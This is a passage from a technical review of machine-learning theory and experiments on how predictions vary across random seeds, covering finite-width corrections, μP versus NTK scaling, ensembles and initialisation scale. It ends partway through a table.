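Simulations also suggest that networks approach their infinite-width limits faster under μP than under standard or NTK scaling. Haas and colleagues found this in a simple model with two layers of weights, which they trained at widths from 64 to 65,536 using 100 seeds. They started each limit from the finite network's own starting function, so the comparison leaves out function noise, which would add to the spread under standard and NTK scaling. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) compared finite networks trained with added noise to infinite-width theory. Networks under μP stayed close to the theory, while the predictions of networks under NTK scaling changed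 with width.

### How fluctuations influence each other

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) give the most detailed account for deep networks in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*. They divide the output sum by γN, where the richness γ controls the strength of feature learning. Setting γ = 1 gives mean-field scaling, and γ = 1/√N gives NTK scaling. Dividing by γN is equivalent to giving an NTK-scaled network an output scale of α = 1/(γ√N).

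The theory describes how a network's predictions and kernels change during training. Over random starting weights, the probability density of each history q of these quantities is proportional to exp(N·S(q)), where N is the network's width and S does not depend on N. As N grows, the density concentrates around the history with the largest S, which is the history of the infinitely wide network. Near this peak, the density is approximately normal, with a covariance of order 1/N that depends on how sharply S curves.

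This covariance depends on raw noise and a set of sensitivities. The raw noise is the variance that a kernel would have if all its neurons were independent and were driven by the training errors of the infinitely wide network. The sensitivities describe how a small change in one quantity at one time alters the others later. For example, if a seed's kernel is slightly too small, its training error falls too slowly. When the network learns features, the larger error then moves the weights further, which changes the kernel again.

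In the lazy limit the kernel is random but fixed, so its noise affects the errors without any feedback. Bordelon and Pehlevan centre the network and split its error into components along the eigenvectors of the infinite-width kernel. Component k shrinks at a rate λₖ. Let Σₖₗ(t, s)/N be the covariance over seeds between component k of the error at time t and component l at time s. For squared-error loss,

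(∂/∂t + λₖ)(∂/∂s + λₗ) Σₖₗ(t, s) = Σₘₙ κₖₘₗₙ Δₘ(t)Δₙ(s).

On the right, the sum runs over m and n, κₖₘₗₙ/N is the covariance between two entries of the kernel, and Δₘ(t) is the error that remains at infinite width. Kernel noise multiplied by this error creates differences between seeds, and the rates λₖ and λₗ on the left make those differences decay. The right side goes to zero as the network fits its data. Until then, a finite network can develop errors in components where the infinitely wide network has none, because a random kernel mixes the components.

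With a single component the solution follows from a short calculation. Suppose one seed's kernel is λ + ε instead of λ. Its error is ye^(−(λ+ε)t), or about ye^(−λt)(1 − εt) for small ε. If ε has variance κ/N, the variance of the error is

κy²t²e^(−2λt)/N.

This variance is zero at the start, peaks at t = 1/λ and returns to zero. In the ReLU example used throughout, λ = 1, κ = 3 and y = 1, so the peak is 0.41/N. For a width of 100, the standard deviation at the peak is 0.064, while the average error is still 0.37. By t = 5 the variance has fallen to 0.0034/N. The spread at the training input is therefore temporary and arises because networks with different seeds learn at different speeds. At other inputs, pure kernel noise remains after training.

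Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the general equation on 500 ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on ten random points with γ = 0.05. The equation predicted the variance along each eigenvector well. The variances depend on the gaps between the learning speeds as well as on the speeds themselves and the label's components, so they did not simply follow the order of the speeds or of the components.

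### Feature learning reduces the spread

To study the rich regime, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 tanh networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on a single example. They measured predictions at that example and at a test input whose normalised inner product with it was 0.5. As in the lazy limit, the variance at the training example rose and then vanished, but it peaked earlier and at a lower value when γ was larger. The variance at the test input grew during training and then levelled off, at a lower value when γ was larger. The infinite-width theory with its 1/N correction closely matched these results.

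This reduction occurs even though the raw kernel noise increases with γ. Bordelon and Pehlevan attribute it to the way disturbances at different times influence each other. As features develop, the kernel grows and the error shrinks rapidly, which damps the effect of the noise. They suggest this may explain why earlier experiments, including those of Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, found less variance in networks that learn features.

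A linear network with one hidden layer allows an exact check for large N. Its output is

f(x) = (1/(γN)) Σᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ·x),

and all the weights start from a normal distribution with variance one. The training input is again (1, 0) with label 1, and the test input is (0.6, 0.8). The average prediction at the test input is 0.6 at every γ. The table gives the results at the end of training with very small steps. Both variance columns for the kernel refer to its value at the training input in a centred network.

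| Richness γ | Mean kernel after training | Raw kernel variance | Actual kernel variance | Test spread, centred | Test spread, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 4.08/N | 4/N | 0.160/N | 64/N |
| 1 | 2.83 | 12/N | 4/N | 0.139/N | 0.91/N |
| 3 | 6.32 | 76/N | 4/N | 0.091/N | 0.22/N |
| 10 | 20.1 | 804/N | 4/N | 0.041/N | 0.064/N |

The raw kernel variance is 4(1 + 2γ²)/N, but feedback between the kernel and the error reduces the actual variance to 4/N. If a seed starts with a small kernel, its error lasts longer and keeps moving the weights, so its kernel grows more than average and partly catches up. The mean kernel grows with γ as 2√(1 + γ²), so the kernel's relative variation between seeds falls. In this example, the variance relative to the squared mean at γ = 3 is a tenth of its value in the lazy limit.

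The fall in the test spread has a related cause. The training input is (1, 0), so each neuron's second input weight uᵢ₂ receives no gradient and keeps its random starting value. In a centred network, the random part of the test prediction is

(0.8/(γN)) Σᵢ (vᵢ − vᵢ at the start) uᵢ₂.

The size of the spread depends on how far the output weights move. When γ is small, these weights must move in proportion to γ, which cancels the division by γ, so the spread does not depend on γ. When γ is large, the input and output weights grow together, and their product grows faster than either. The output weights then need to move only in proportion to √γ, so the spread falls roughly as 1/γ.

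Without centring, the output weights' starting values also contribute to the spread, which is 0.64√(1 + γ²)/(γ²N). At γ = 1/√N, which is NTK scaling, this is about 0.64 at any large width. Raising γ from 0.1 to 1 reduces the ordinary network's spread about 70-fold, almost entirely because its starting function is smaller. The same change reduces the centred network's spread by only 13%. An experiment that varies γ without centring therefore combines both effects, and the smaller starting function matters far more at low richness.

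### Many examples, many dimensions and many layers

The effects of finite width grow with the number of training examples. Bordelon and Pehlevan analysed a linear network with one hidden layer and n training inputs at right angles to each other, keeping the total size of the labels fixed. In an infinitely wide network, the vector of n training errors points in the same direction as the labels. A network of finite width N also has random errors in the other n − 1 directions, each with a variance of order 1/N. Together, these errors add an amount of order n/N to the total squared training error during training, while the shift in the average prediction adds only an amount of order 1/N. Stronger feature learning reduces the variance here too.

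The same result applies to online learning, in which the network trains on each example only once, with the input dimension D in place of n. If the inputs are random and the correct function is linear, the finite network has random errors in D − 1 directions that are irrelevant to the task. These errors add an amount of order D/N to its test error. A network with 100 inputs therefore needs about ten times the width of one with 10 inputs to keep this part of the error equally small. This calculation includes the effect of the random starting weights but not the noise from drawing examples at random.

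These results come from the first term of an expansion in 1/N, which becomes inaccurate when n approaches N. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* likewise notes that kernels must then be treated as random matrices, whose eigenvalues differ considerably from their infinite-width values. This seriously restricts the theory in practice, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while common image classifiers have at most a few thousand channels per layer. The 1/N rule may still hold roughly for such networks, but the theory does not guarantee it.

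Depth adds another source of variance. In linear networks of depth four trained on one example, noise in the hidden layers' kernels accumulated from the input towards the output, and noise in the gradients accumulated from the output towards the input. Stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, which it did not do in networks with one hidden layer. Stronger feature learning still reduced the final variance of the tangent kernel relative to its squared mean, so deep networks that learn features more strongly should end training closer to their infinite-width limit.

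Large learning rates do not necessarily increase the spread. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on a single example. They used a learning rate η so large that the kernel grew to 2/η, the value at which gradient descent in a linear model becomes unstable, and then oscillated around it. The variance between seeds decreased, even after the oscillations began.

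Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation has the rigour of theoretical physics but is not a formal proof. It assumes that the expansion in 1/N is valid and that a single peak dominates the probability density. It also holds γ fixed while N grows, so it does not cover a network of fixed width that starts from ever smaller weights. The full calculation is computationally demanding because, for a deep network trained for T steps on n examples, it involves a matrix with about T⁴n⁴ entries, or 10¹⁶ for 100 steps and 100 examples.

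### A test on photographs

Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained convolutional networks with six layers of weights on CIFAR-10, using mean-field scaling, squared-error loss and γ = 0.2. At each width they trained eight networks that saw the same batches in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

When Bordelon and Pehlevan compared widths at equal training accuracy of the ensemble, the wider networks had consistently less variance between seeds, as the theory predicts. At equal training times, the wider networks had more variance, but they also learned faster. A mean-field network starts with an output near zero, so networks that have learned little make similar predictions whatever their seed. Width and starting scale can both change the speed of training, so any comparison of seed spread across them should account for how much the networks have learned.

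The difference in speed is an effect of finite width. The ensemble's training loss fell approximately as e^(−Rt), and for networks of width N, the rate R differed from its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/N. The measured rates deviated from this relation at widths below about 100. Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect that narrow networks have a smaller average kernel. Averaging over many seeds removes the random differences between networks but not the delay they share, so a large ensemble of narrow networks does not behave like one very wide network.

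In another experiment, they varied γ at a width of 64, with ten networks per setting. They scaled the learning rate with √γ to keep training times similar. Richer networks had less variance throughout training, while training and test accuracy changed little with γ. They measured variance as the average error of a single network divided by the error of the ensemble, so the result describes disagreement relative to the ensemble's error.

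This result agrees with the theory but does not show how much of the reduction comes from feature learning. The paper does not report centring these networks, and their starting output is proportional to 1/(γ√N), so a larger γ also made that output smaller. In the linear example, the smaller starting output accounts for most of the reduction at low richness. Repeating the experiment with centred networks would separate the two effects.

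## Experiments that vary width and output scale

An experiment has to remove the starting function before it can measure how much feature learning itself reduces the spread across seeds. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* by subtracting each network's untrained output before training. In the kernel regime, the predictions of these centred networks vary across seeds only because of kernel noise, which does not depend on the output scale α. If the spread still changes with α, it must be because the kernel changes during training.

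### Centred networks at five output scales

The networks had three layers of weights, ReLU neurons, no biases and NTK scaling, with starting weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. A multiplier σ in every layer set the output scale to α = σ³. The five values of α ran from 0.1 to 20, so σ ran from 0.46 to 2.7. At the main width of N = 1,000, even α = 0.1 is about three times 1/√N, so the experiment only reaches the edge of the feature-learning regime.

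Each input was a random point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Its label was a polynomial of its position along one direction, with no noise added. For every setting, Atanasov and colleagues drew 20 training sets and 20 sets of starting weights, and trained a network on each of the 400 combinations by gradient descent on the full training set. Networks with the same training set therefore differed only in their starting weights.

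The spread in predictions across random seeds adds to a single network's squared error. Averaging 20 networks leaves only a twentieth of that spread, so comparing the error of one network with that of the average shows roughly how much of the error comes from the spread.

The spread's share of the error grew with the number of training examples n. Let n½ be the number of training examples at which averaging the networks' predictions removes half the error. In these experiments, n½ grew roughly as √N, where N is the width, so quadrupling the width roughly doubled n½.

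The √N scaling depends on the task. An infinitely wide kernel network learns these polynomials quickly, with an error that falls as 1/n². The spread is of order 1/N and falls much more slowly with more data, so the two are equal when n is proportional to √N. If the infinite-width error fell as n^(−β), the same reasoning would make n½ proportional to N^(1/β). Atanasov and colleagues expect β to be below 2 on most realistic tasks. With β = ½, quadrupling the width would multiply n½ by 16, so seed spread would become the larger source of error only at a much larger n than in their experiment.

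Reducing α raised n½. At a fixed number of examples, networks with small α had a lower test error, and the spread made up a smaller share of that error, so the spread itself must have been smaller. A smaller starting function cannot explain this, because the networks were centred. This result is the clearest evidence so far that feature learning itself reduces the spread, but the target depended on a single direction in the input, which favours networks that can learn features.

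Networks with large α always had a higher test error than the infinitely wide kernel network, and averaging 20 of them removed most of the difference. Networks with small α had a lower test error than the kernel network over a middle range of n. With enough data, they also had a higher error than the kernel network, and averaging then helped them too.

Atanasov and colleagues also trained some networks without centring. At small α this made almost no difference. At large α the uncentred networks had a higher test error, as expected from their large starting functions, but averaging removed a smaller fraction of this error than it did for centred networks. Linear theory predicts the opposite, since averaging removes function noise as well as kernel noise. The discrepancy probably arises because, as Chizat and colleagues pointed out, an uncentred network never becomes fully lazy, however large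 α is.

Atanasov and colleagues trained centred residual networks of width 64 to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, with α from 0.001 to 1 and 512 to 32,768 training images. They used five training sets of each size and 20 networks for each. As with the polynomials, lower α gave lower error, and with enough images, averaging helped the lazier networks more. The variance of the richest networks began to fall again at the largest training sets, which did not happen with the polynomials. Here each network was also trained on the images in its own random order, so the starting weights are not the only source of the spread.

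### The spread of the loss is a different quantity

More data thus made the spread a larger part of the error in the polynomial experiments. Elsharkawy and colleagues (2025) found that the standard deviation of the test loss becomes a constant fraction of its mean, which may seem to conflict with this result. They trained 150 networks for each training-set size, with normally distributed starting weights, NTK scaling and only 30 neurons in each hidden layer. The fraction was of the same order of magnitude as in the infinite-width calculation.

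The two results concern different quantities. The test loss is an average over many inputs, so deviations at different inputs can cancel. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is exactly right and each network deviates from it independently at 10,000 test inputs. All of the error then comes from the spread, but the standard deviation of the loss is only 1.4% of its mean. It would be 141% if each network's deviations had the same sign and size at every input. Halving every deviation would not change either percentage.

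The fraction can therefore stay constant when the spread makes up most of the error, and also when the spread shrinks in proportion to the rest of the error. The fraction can also vary within a task. On the particle-energy data, switching from gradient descent to Adam changed it by more than a factor of two.

### Widening networks that keep their starting function

Centring removes the part of the spread that should remain at infinite width, so the polynomial experiments cannot show whether an ordinary network's spread levels off as it widens. In 2018, Neal and colleagues measured the spread in ordinary networks with one hidden layer. They trained the networks on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, without weight decay or altered copies of the images. On MNIST, training continued for 500 passes through the data, long after the networks had fitted it. Each training set was drawn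 with replacement from the original data and contained about 63% of the original examples.

The variance over seeds was large in networks too narrow to fit the data. Once the networks were wide enough to fit it, the variance over seeds fell steadily with width. The variance over training sets rose slowly and then levelled off, so it made up most of the total variance in wide networks.

Atanasov and colleagues found the reverse, with most of the variance coming from the starting weights. The difference in tasks is a plausible reason. A few thousand examples determine a noise-free polynomial almost completely, so training on another sample gives nearly the same function, which is not true of photographs. The two groups also split the variance differently, but this does not explain the disagreement. Neal and colleagues included the interaction between seed and data in the seed's share, which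 makes that share larger, while Atanasov and colleagues counted it separately.

Several checks support the downward trend in total variance. Neal and colleagues found the same trend with only 100 MNIST images. They also found it when they replaced SGD with full gradient descent or with LBFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss, so the random order of the examples cannot be the main cause. In a regression task with 80 noisy points on a sine curve, 100 networks of width 10,000 learned much more similar functions than 100 networks of width 15.

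With 100 images, the variance fell as the networks widened if the learning rate was tuned for each width, but followed a U-shaped curve if the learning rate was 0.01 at every width. Deeper networks had slightly more variance, though in the best-controlled comparison the test error rose by only about 0.1% between 25 and 200 layers.

### Could these plots have shown a plateau?

Infinite-width theory predicts that under standard scaling, the seed variance falls towards a positive floor set by function noise as width grows. Neal and colleagues describe this variance as vanishing. The two may not conflict, because PyTorch's default starting weights, which they used, make the floor low.

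For a fully connected layer with k inputs, PyTorch draws weights and biases from a uniform distribution between −1/√k and 1/√k. The variance is 1/(3k), a third of LeCun's value. The uniform shape makes little difference here, because the output of a wide network is close to normal anyway. The smaller variance matters more. Take a wide network with one hidden ReLU layer and d inputs with mean square m. Each weighted sum in the hidden layer has variance (m + 1/d)/3, ReLU halves its mean square, and the output weights contribute another factor of 1/3. Each output of the untrained network therefore has a variance of about

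(m + 1/d)/18.

If the pixels have a mean square of one, the starting variance is 0.056 per output, or 0.56 summed over ten classes. Raw MNIST pixels between 0 and 1 have a mean square of about 0.11, which reduces the sum to 0.06. Under He's rule, the starting variance would be about 36 times as large.

Training then removes part of this variance, and the rest is the floor. In narrow networks, the variance over seeds is much larger, and in wide ones the variance over training sets dominates. On the plots, a fall to 0.01, for example, would look much like a fall to zero. They therefore show that the spread falls with width, but are weak evidence that it falls to zero.

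Two features of the design make a floor even harder to see. First, networks of every width used the same learning rate on each full image dataset. Under standard scaling, the tangent kernel grows with width, so wider networks train faster at a fixed learning rate and may have removed more of their starting function by the end of training. Neal and colleagues found the same trend however long they trained after the networks had fitted the data, so faster training is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Second, their definition of variance allows the output to be a probability, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 hide differences between the raw outputs.

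In their 2019 paper on the number of parameters, Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that function noise should leave some spread at infinite width, but argued that it was negligible with their large training set. Subtracting the starting function did not qualitatively change their results. It is therefore plausible that little spread would remain at infinite width for their networks, which trained on 10,000 examples with only ten input numbers each. Assuming the same for high-dimensional inputs would be riskier, because in experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues, ensembles with function noise alone still had a variance of 0.22 after training on all of MNIST.

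### From differing outputs to extra mistakes

Classification error counts only wrong answers, so it is less directly related to the spread of predictions across seeds than squared error is. Geiger and colleagues worked out the relationship for two classes, where the sign of the output f decides the class and the decision boundary is the set of inputs with f = 0.

Let f̄ be the average output over seeds, and let δf be one network's deviation from it. The deviation moves the decision boundary by a distance of about

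δ = δf/‖∇f‖,

where ‖∇f‖ is the slope of the output with respect to the input. A steep output crosses zero at nearly the same place even if its value shifts a little. For a small shift, the change in the error rate has a part proportional to δ and a part proportional to δ². Deviations average to zero over seeds, so to leading order the first part cancels and the average error rises in proportion to δ². The δ² part is positive when the average network's boundary is close to the best possible one. Seed spread could in principle improve a badly placed boundary.

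Dividing by the slope matters when comparing output scales, because multiplying a trained classifier's output by ten makes its variance a hundred times as large without changing the classes it predicts. A larger spread in raw outputs means more disagreement about classes only if the slope has not grown with it.

If kernel noise dominates, δf is of order 1/√N, so the extra classification error should fall as 1/N, or as p^(−1/2), where p is the number of parameters. Averaging M networks should divide the extra error by M.

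To test this, Geiger and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, with 20 seeds at each size. The loss was zero for any output on the correct side of zero by at least 1. They initialised the weights as random orthogonal matrices, whose entries are not independent, and trained with Adam on the full training set, so the experiment differs from gradient descent with isotropic Gaussian weights.

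The extra error did fall as 1/M when they averaged more networks. For the dependence on size, they fitted

extra error = 7.6/p^(1/2) − 59/p^(3/4).

This gives 1.4 percentage points at 100,000 parameters and 0.6 at a million. The second term cancels 44% of the first at 100,000 parameters and 25% at a million. One reason it is this large is that the slope also fell as the networks grew, from about 5.0 to 3.7 over the same range, which partly offset the reduction in spread. When Geiger and colleagues fitted a single power with a free exponent, they got p^(−0.42) instead of p^(−0.5). The data are consistent with the predicted rate but do not determine it precisely.

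Single networks kept improving as they grew, but the averaged predictions of 20 networks had nearly the same test error at every size large enough to fit the data. Most of the benefit of size in this experiment therefore came from a smaller spread of predictions across random seeds, and averaging small networks gave the same benefit.

### The peak where a network can just fit its data

The spread has a sharp peak at p*, the number of parameters at which the network can only just fit the training set, so it does not fall with width everywhere. The peak arises because the loss requires an output of at least 1 on the correct side for every example, and the difficulty of meeting this requirement depends on the size of the margin relative to the typical size of the output f. A network with slightly more than p* parameters can achieve only a small relative margin, roughly proportional to p − p*,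 where p is its number of parameters. To reach a margin of 1, it must make its whole output larger, in proportion to 1/(p − p*).

Geiger and colleagues measured this growth in the output and found that longer training made it sharper. Predictions from different seeds differ more as the output grows, and the test error peaks at the same place. Averaging 20 networks is not enough to remove the peak.

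A study that compares only two or three widths could therefore find that the spread rises with width, if its wider networks are closer to p*. The peak's location also depends on the training set, because more examples require a larger network.

### Feature-learning networks at realistic sizes

These experiments used small networks, and most used scalings under which widening a network weakens feature learning. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used μP, which keeps feature learning equally strong as width grows. They trained residual networks on photographs, and transformers, the usual design for language models, on text. Most runs were close to a single pass through the data. The networks in an ensemble had different random seeds but trained on the same batches in the same order.

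Networks of different widths behaved very similarly once they were wide enough, even in their outputs on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million CIFAR-like images, networks with a width of 128 matched wider ones for a whole pass through the data. On ImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, networks needed a width of about 512 to do so for four passes with heavily altered images. Transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched the wide ones early in training and then fell behind.

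Vyas and colleagues report that the variance over starting weights is inversely proportional to width, as mean-field theory predicts. Many of their plots show the loss or the distance from the widest network. Both measures include errors that all seeds share, so the plots are better evidence that predictions converge than that the variance is exactly inversely proportional to width. Five years earlier, Neal and colleagues had also found that variance falls with width in much smaller networks, but theory predicts no floor on the variance under μP. When Vyas and colleagues set the starting output to zero in one test, the distances between networks of different widths barely changed. Function noise therefore seems to matter little under μP, even without centring.

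They also compared the scalings using a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, set up so that NTK scaling and μP gave identical networks at a width of 128. As width increased beyond 128, the networks under NTK scaling learned more slowly and did worse, while those under μP learned slightly faster.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that each scaling rule contains a free constant, so standard scaling and μP can agree exactly at any one width. The same is true of any other pair of scalings, so a measurement at a single width cannot show which scaling a network follows.

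The 1/N rate does not describe the whole effect of width late in training. Vyas and colleagues fitted the training loss after two passes through ImageNet, or one through Wikitext-103, with a constant plus a term proportional to N^(−b). The exponent b differed between the two tasks and was clearly different from 1, the value that an expansion in 1/N around the infinite-width limit would predict for both.

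### Many narrow networks or one wide one

Geiger and colleagues concluded that averaging several networks somewhat larger than p* works best for a given amount of computing. Their strongest example was a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 seeds per width. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels had average accuracies of 67% to 72%, while averaging the 20 networks of each width gave 80.5% to 80.7%. A single network with 1,280 channels reached about 77.5%, despite having about 20 times as many weights between its convolutional layers as twenty 64-channel networks combined.

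Vyas and colleagues found the opposite in single-pass training, where ensembles of narrow networks did worse than one wide network on both images and text. Averaging helped the narrow networks, but most of their disadvantage was common to all seeds. The gap was larger on harder tasks. Small ensemble size cannot explain the gap, because averaging more than three networks on ImageNet made little further difference.

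A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose that networks of width N have a seed spread of v/N, and that even an infinitely large ensemble of them has an error b/N above that of an infinitely wide network. An ensemble of M networks then has an excess error of

b/N + v/(MN).

If the compute needed for a network grows as N², a compute budget C is enough for M = C/N² networks, and the excess becomes b/N + vN/C. The excess is smallest when N² = bC/v, which gives M = v/b. The best number of networks is therefore the ratio of the spread to the shared error. This ratio doesn't depend on the budget, so a larger budget should go into wider networks. If v is smaller than b, a single network is best.

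The table gives the excess error for four ways of spending the same budget.

| Networks | Width | Excess if v = 16 and b = 1 | Excess if v = 1 and b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0170 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0085 |
| 16 | 250 | 0.0080 | 0.0163 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0116 | 0.0401 |

The digit networks of Geiger and colleagues had a b close to zero, since their ensembles had nearly the same error at every size. Ensembles just above p* did slightly better than ensembles of very large networks, especially with convolutional networks, so b was if anything negative. Under the model, narrower networks are then better, until the peak near p* makes their spread too large. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, b was much larger than v.

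The scaling probably accounts for part of this difference. Under standard or NTK scaling, but not under μP, wider networks tend to learn features less, which can cancel the other advantages of width. Geiger and colleagues suggested that changes in the kernel during training might explain why their smaller networks did better in ensembles.

Repeated data probably explains another part. Networks that see the same examples many times can fit them completely, and differences between seeds then make up more of the remaining error. Vyas and colleagues trained μP networks for many passes over 50,000 images, half of which had noisy labels. The variance over seeds was much larger than with clean labels, and some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wider ones. With 200,000 clean images, both the spread and the shared error on test images fell to nearly zero as width increased,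 even though the networks had seen the training images many times.

Vyas and colleagues traced the error that narrow networks share to their average kernel in a simple case, where networks with a large output scale learn a quadratic polynomial. The average kernel of narrow networks had nearly the same eigenvalues as that of wide ones, and so the same range of learning speeds, but more of the target function lay along the slow eigenvectors. Networks from every seed therefore learned the polynomial more slowly, and averaging their outputs could not correct for this. The kernels of trained residual networks on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern.

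Atanasov and colleagues averaged the tangent kernels of width-100 networks trained from different seeds, then used the averaged kernel for regression. For lazy networks, this gave a clearly lower error than averaging the networks' outputs. This is because predictions depend on the inverse of the kernel matrix, so noise in the kernel changes the average prediction as well as spreading out the individual predictions. For networks with strong feature learning, the two methods gave almost the same result.

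For a new task, a few runs can give a rough estimate of v/b. Half the squared difference between the predictions of two networks trained from different seeds, averaged over test inputs, estimates the spread at one width. To estimate the shared part, one can measure the error of a small ensemble at two widths, subtract the spread that the ensemble has not averaged away at each width, and take the difference. Both estimates should come from networks trained for the full intended run, because the shared error of narrow networks grows as training continues.

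## Experiments that vary the scale of the starting weights

Linear theory predicts that seed spread depends strongly on the initialisation scale σ, growing as σ^(2L) in a ReLU network with L layers of weights. Several groups have varied σ directly, but most recorded how well networks perform at each σ, and only a few recorded how much networks with the same σ differ.

### Initialisation memory

In the largest of these sweeps, Das and colleagues trained the nine-layer residual network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 at 25 values of σ from 0.1 to 2.5. Weights in a layer with fan-in k started with variance σ²/k, so σ = 1 is LeCun's rule. They combined each σ with five batch sizes from 16 to 256 and five optimisers: SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon, a recent method that adjusts whole weight matrices at once. With ten seeds per combination, they trained 6,250 networks, each for 300 passes through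 40,000 images with a learning rate that decayed from 0.001. For each network, they kept the weights from the pass with the lowest loss on 10,000 validation images.

They define initialisation memory as the gap between the best and worst average accuracy:

memory = max_σ E_s[A(σ, s)] − min_σ E_s[A(σ, s)].

Here A(σ, s) is the test accuracy of the network with scale σ and seed s. Initialisation memory compares averages over seeds, so it does not measure the spread across seeds.

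With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ = 2.5, although average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. In a test with one seed per setting, training for 5,000 passes at a constant learning rate still left a gap of about 26 points. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so weight decay cannot explain its smaller gap.

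SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared weights) of strength 0.01 also reduced the gap to 0.3 points. A standard tuned recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, gave 94.2% at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5, the only two scales tested.

Smaller batches narrowed the gap somewhat. At a batch size of 16, the gap was 22.8 points with plain SGD, 10.9 with momentum and 1.6 with Adam. All runs made the same number of passes through the data, so runs with smaller batches also took more steps.

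Some of the smallest gaps may be noise. With Adam and a batch size of 16, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across seeds, so an average over ten seeds has a standard error of about 0.44. If σ had no effect, the highest and lowest of 25 independent averages would still differ by about 1.7 points.

### Differences between seeds at the same scale

Das and colleagues report the standard deviation of test accuracy over ten seeds, but not how much predictions differ between seeds. The table shows the means and standard deviations of test accuracy, in percent, for a batch size of 128.

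| Training | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.8 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 85.0 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.7 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 62.0 ± 0.5 | 58.6 ± 0.7 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 84.1 ± 1.9 | 85.3 ± 1.2 | 84.8 ± 0.8 | 81.7 ± 1.4 | 77.2 ± 2.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, L2 penalty | 88.6 ± 0.3 | 88.7 ± 0.1 | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 88.4 ± 0.1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 86.9 ± 2.3 | 87.9 ± 2.4 | 87.6 ± 1.4 | 86.1 ± 0.5 | 84.5 ± 0.5 |

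Initialisation memory can fall while variation between seeds rises. Raising SGD's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the gap from 26.5 to 8.1 points but made the standard deviation over seeds several times as large at most scales. Adding the L2 penalty at a learning rate of 0.01 made both small. In an extreme case, the tuned recipe at a batch size of 16, accuracy still depended little on σ, but its standard deviation over seeds was 6.4 points at σ = 0.1, because training nearly diverged in the first pass for some seeds and never fully recovered.

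With Adam, the apparent fall in standard deviation as σ grows comes mostly from choosing the pass with the lowest validation loss. At σ = 0.1, that pass was the 35th of 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 22 passes across seeds. After all 300 passes, the standard deviation of validation accuracy was 0.3 points at σ = 0.1 and 0.4 points at σ = 2.5. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, it rose from 0.2 to 0.6 points between the same two values of σ.

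Deeper networks give no clear trend either. With SGD and a batch size of 128, the 56-layer ResNet-56 reached 71.3 ± 4.9% at σ = 0.1 and 47.1 ± 1.9% at σ = 2.5. At the larger scale it fitted only about 61% of its training images, so the σ = 2.5 result comes from networks that failed to train. In all the experiments, the seed set both the starting weights and the order of the batches, so the starting weights are not the only source of variation.

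Average accuracy limits how much networks can disagree. Two networks that are each right on a fraction a of the images can give different answers on at most 2(1 − a) of them. For SGD at the low learning rate, this limit rises from 30% of images at σ = 0.1 to 83% at σ = 2.5. For the tuned recipe, it is 12% at both scales. Actual disagreement could be much lower than these limits.

If errors on different images are independent, the share of images on which exactly one of two networks is right is roughly 2n times the variance of accuracy, where n is the number of test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* found that assuming independence predicts the variance of accuracy well for networks trained to convergence. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation of 0.3 points at σ = 0.1 gives a share of 18%, which is plausible. The standard deviation of 0.7 points at σ = 2.5 would give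 98%, but the share can be at most 49% at that accuracy if errors are independent. Either the networks at large σ also differ in overall quality, or ten seeds are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Three clocks

Das and colleagues use a model with two weights to explain why training methods differ. Let the output be uvx, and suppose that the data require uv = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes D = u² − v², so the starting weights determine which pair it reaches. The final squared length of the weights is

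u² + v² = √(D² + 4).

If u starts at 1 and v at 6, D is −35 and the squared length ends at about 35, whereas the shortest solution has a squared length of 2.

Larger steps do change D. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv, one step with learning rate η multiplies D by exactly 1 − η²g². With full gradient descent, g goes to zero as the model fits the data, and D stops changing. With SGD, different batches are fitted best by different values of uv, so g² stays at a level proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size. An L2 penalty of strength λ also shrinks D, multiplying it by e^(−2λt) after training time t. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a different number, which breaks the cancellation that keeps D constant, so D can change in proportion to η instead of η².

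This gives three clocks, each a sum over training steps:

| Source of change | Clock |
|---|---|
| Noise in SGD's steps | Σ η²/b |
| L2 penalty | λ Σ η |
| Adaptive steps | Σ η |

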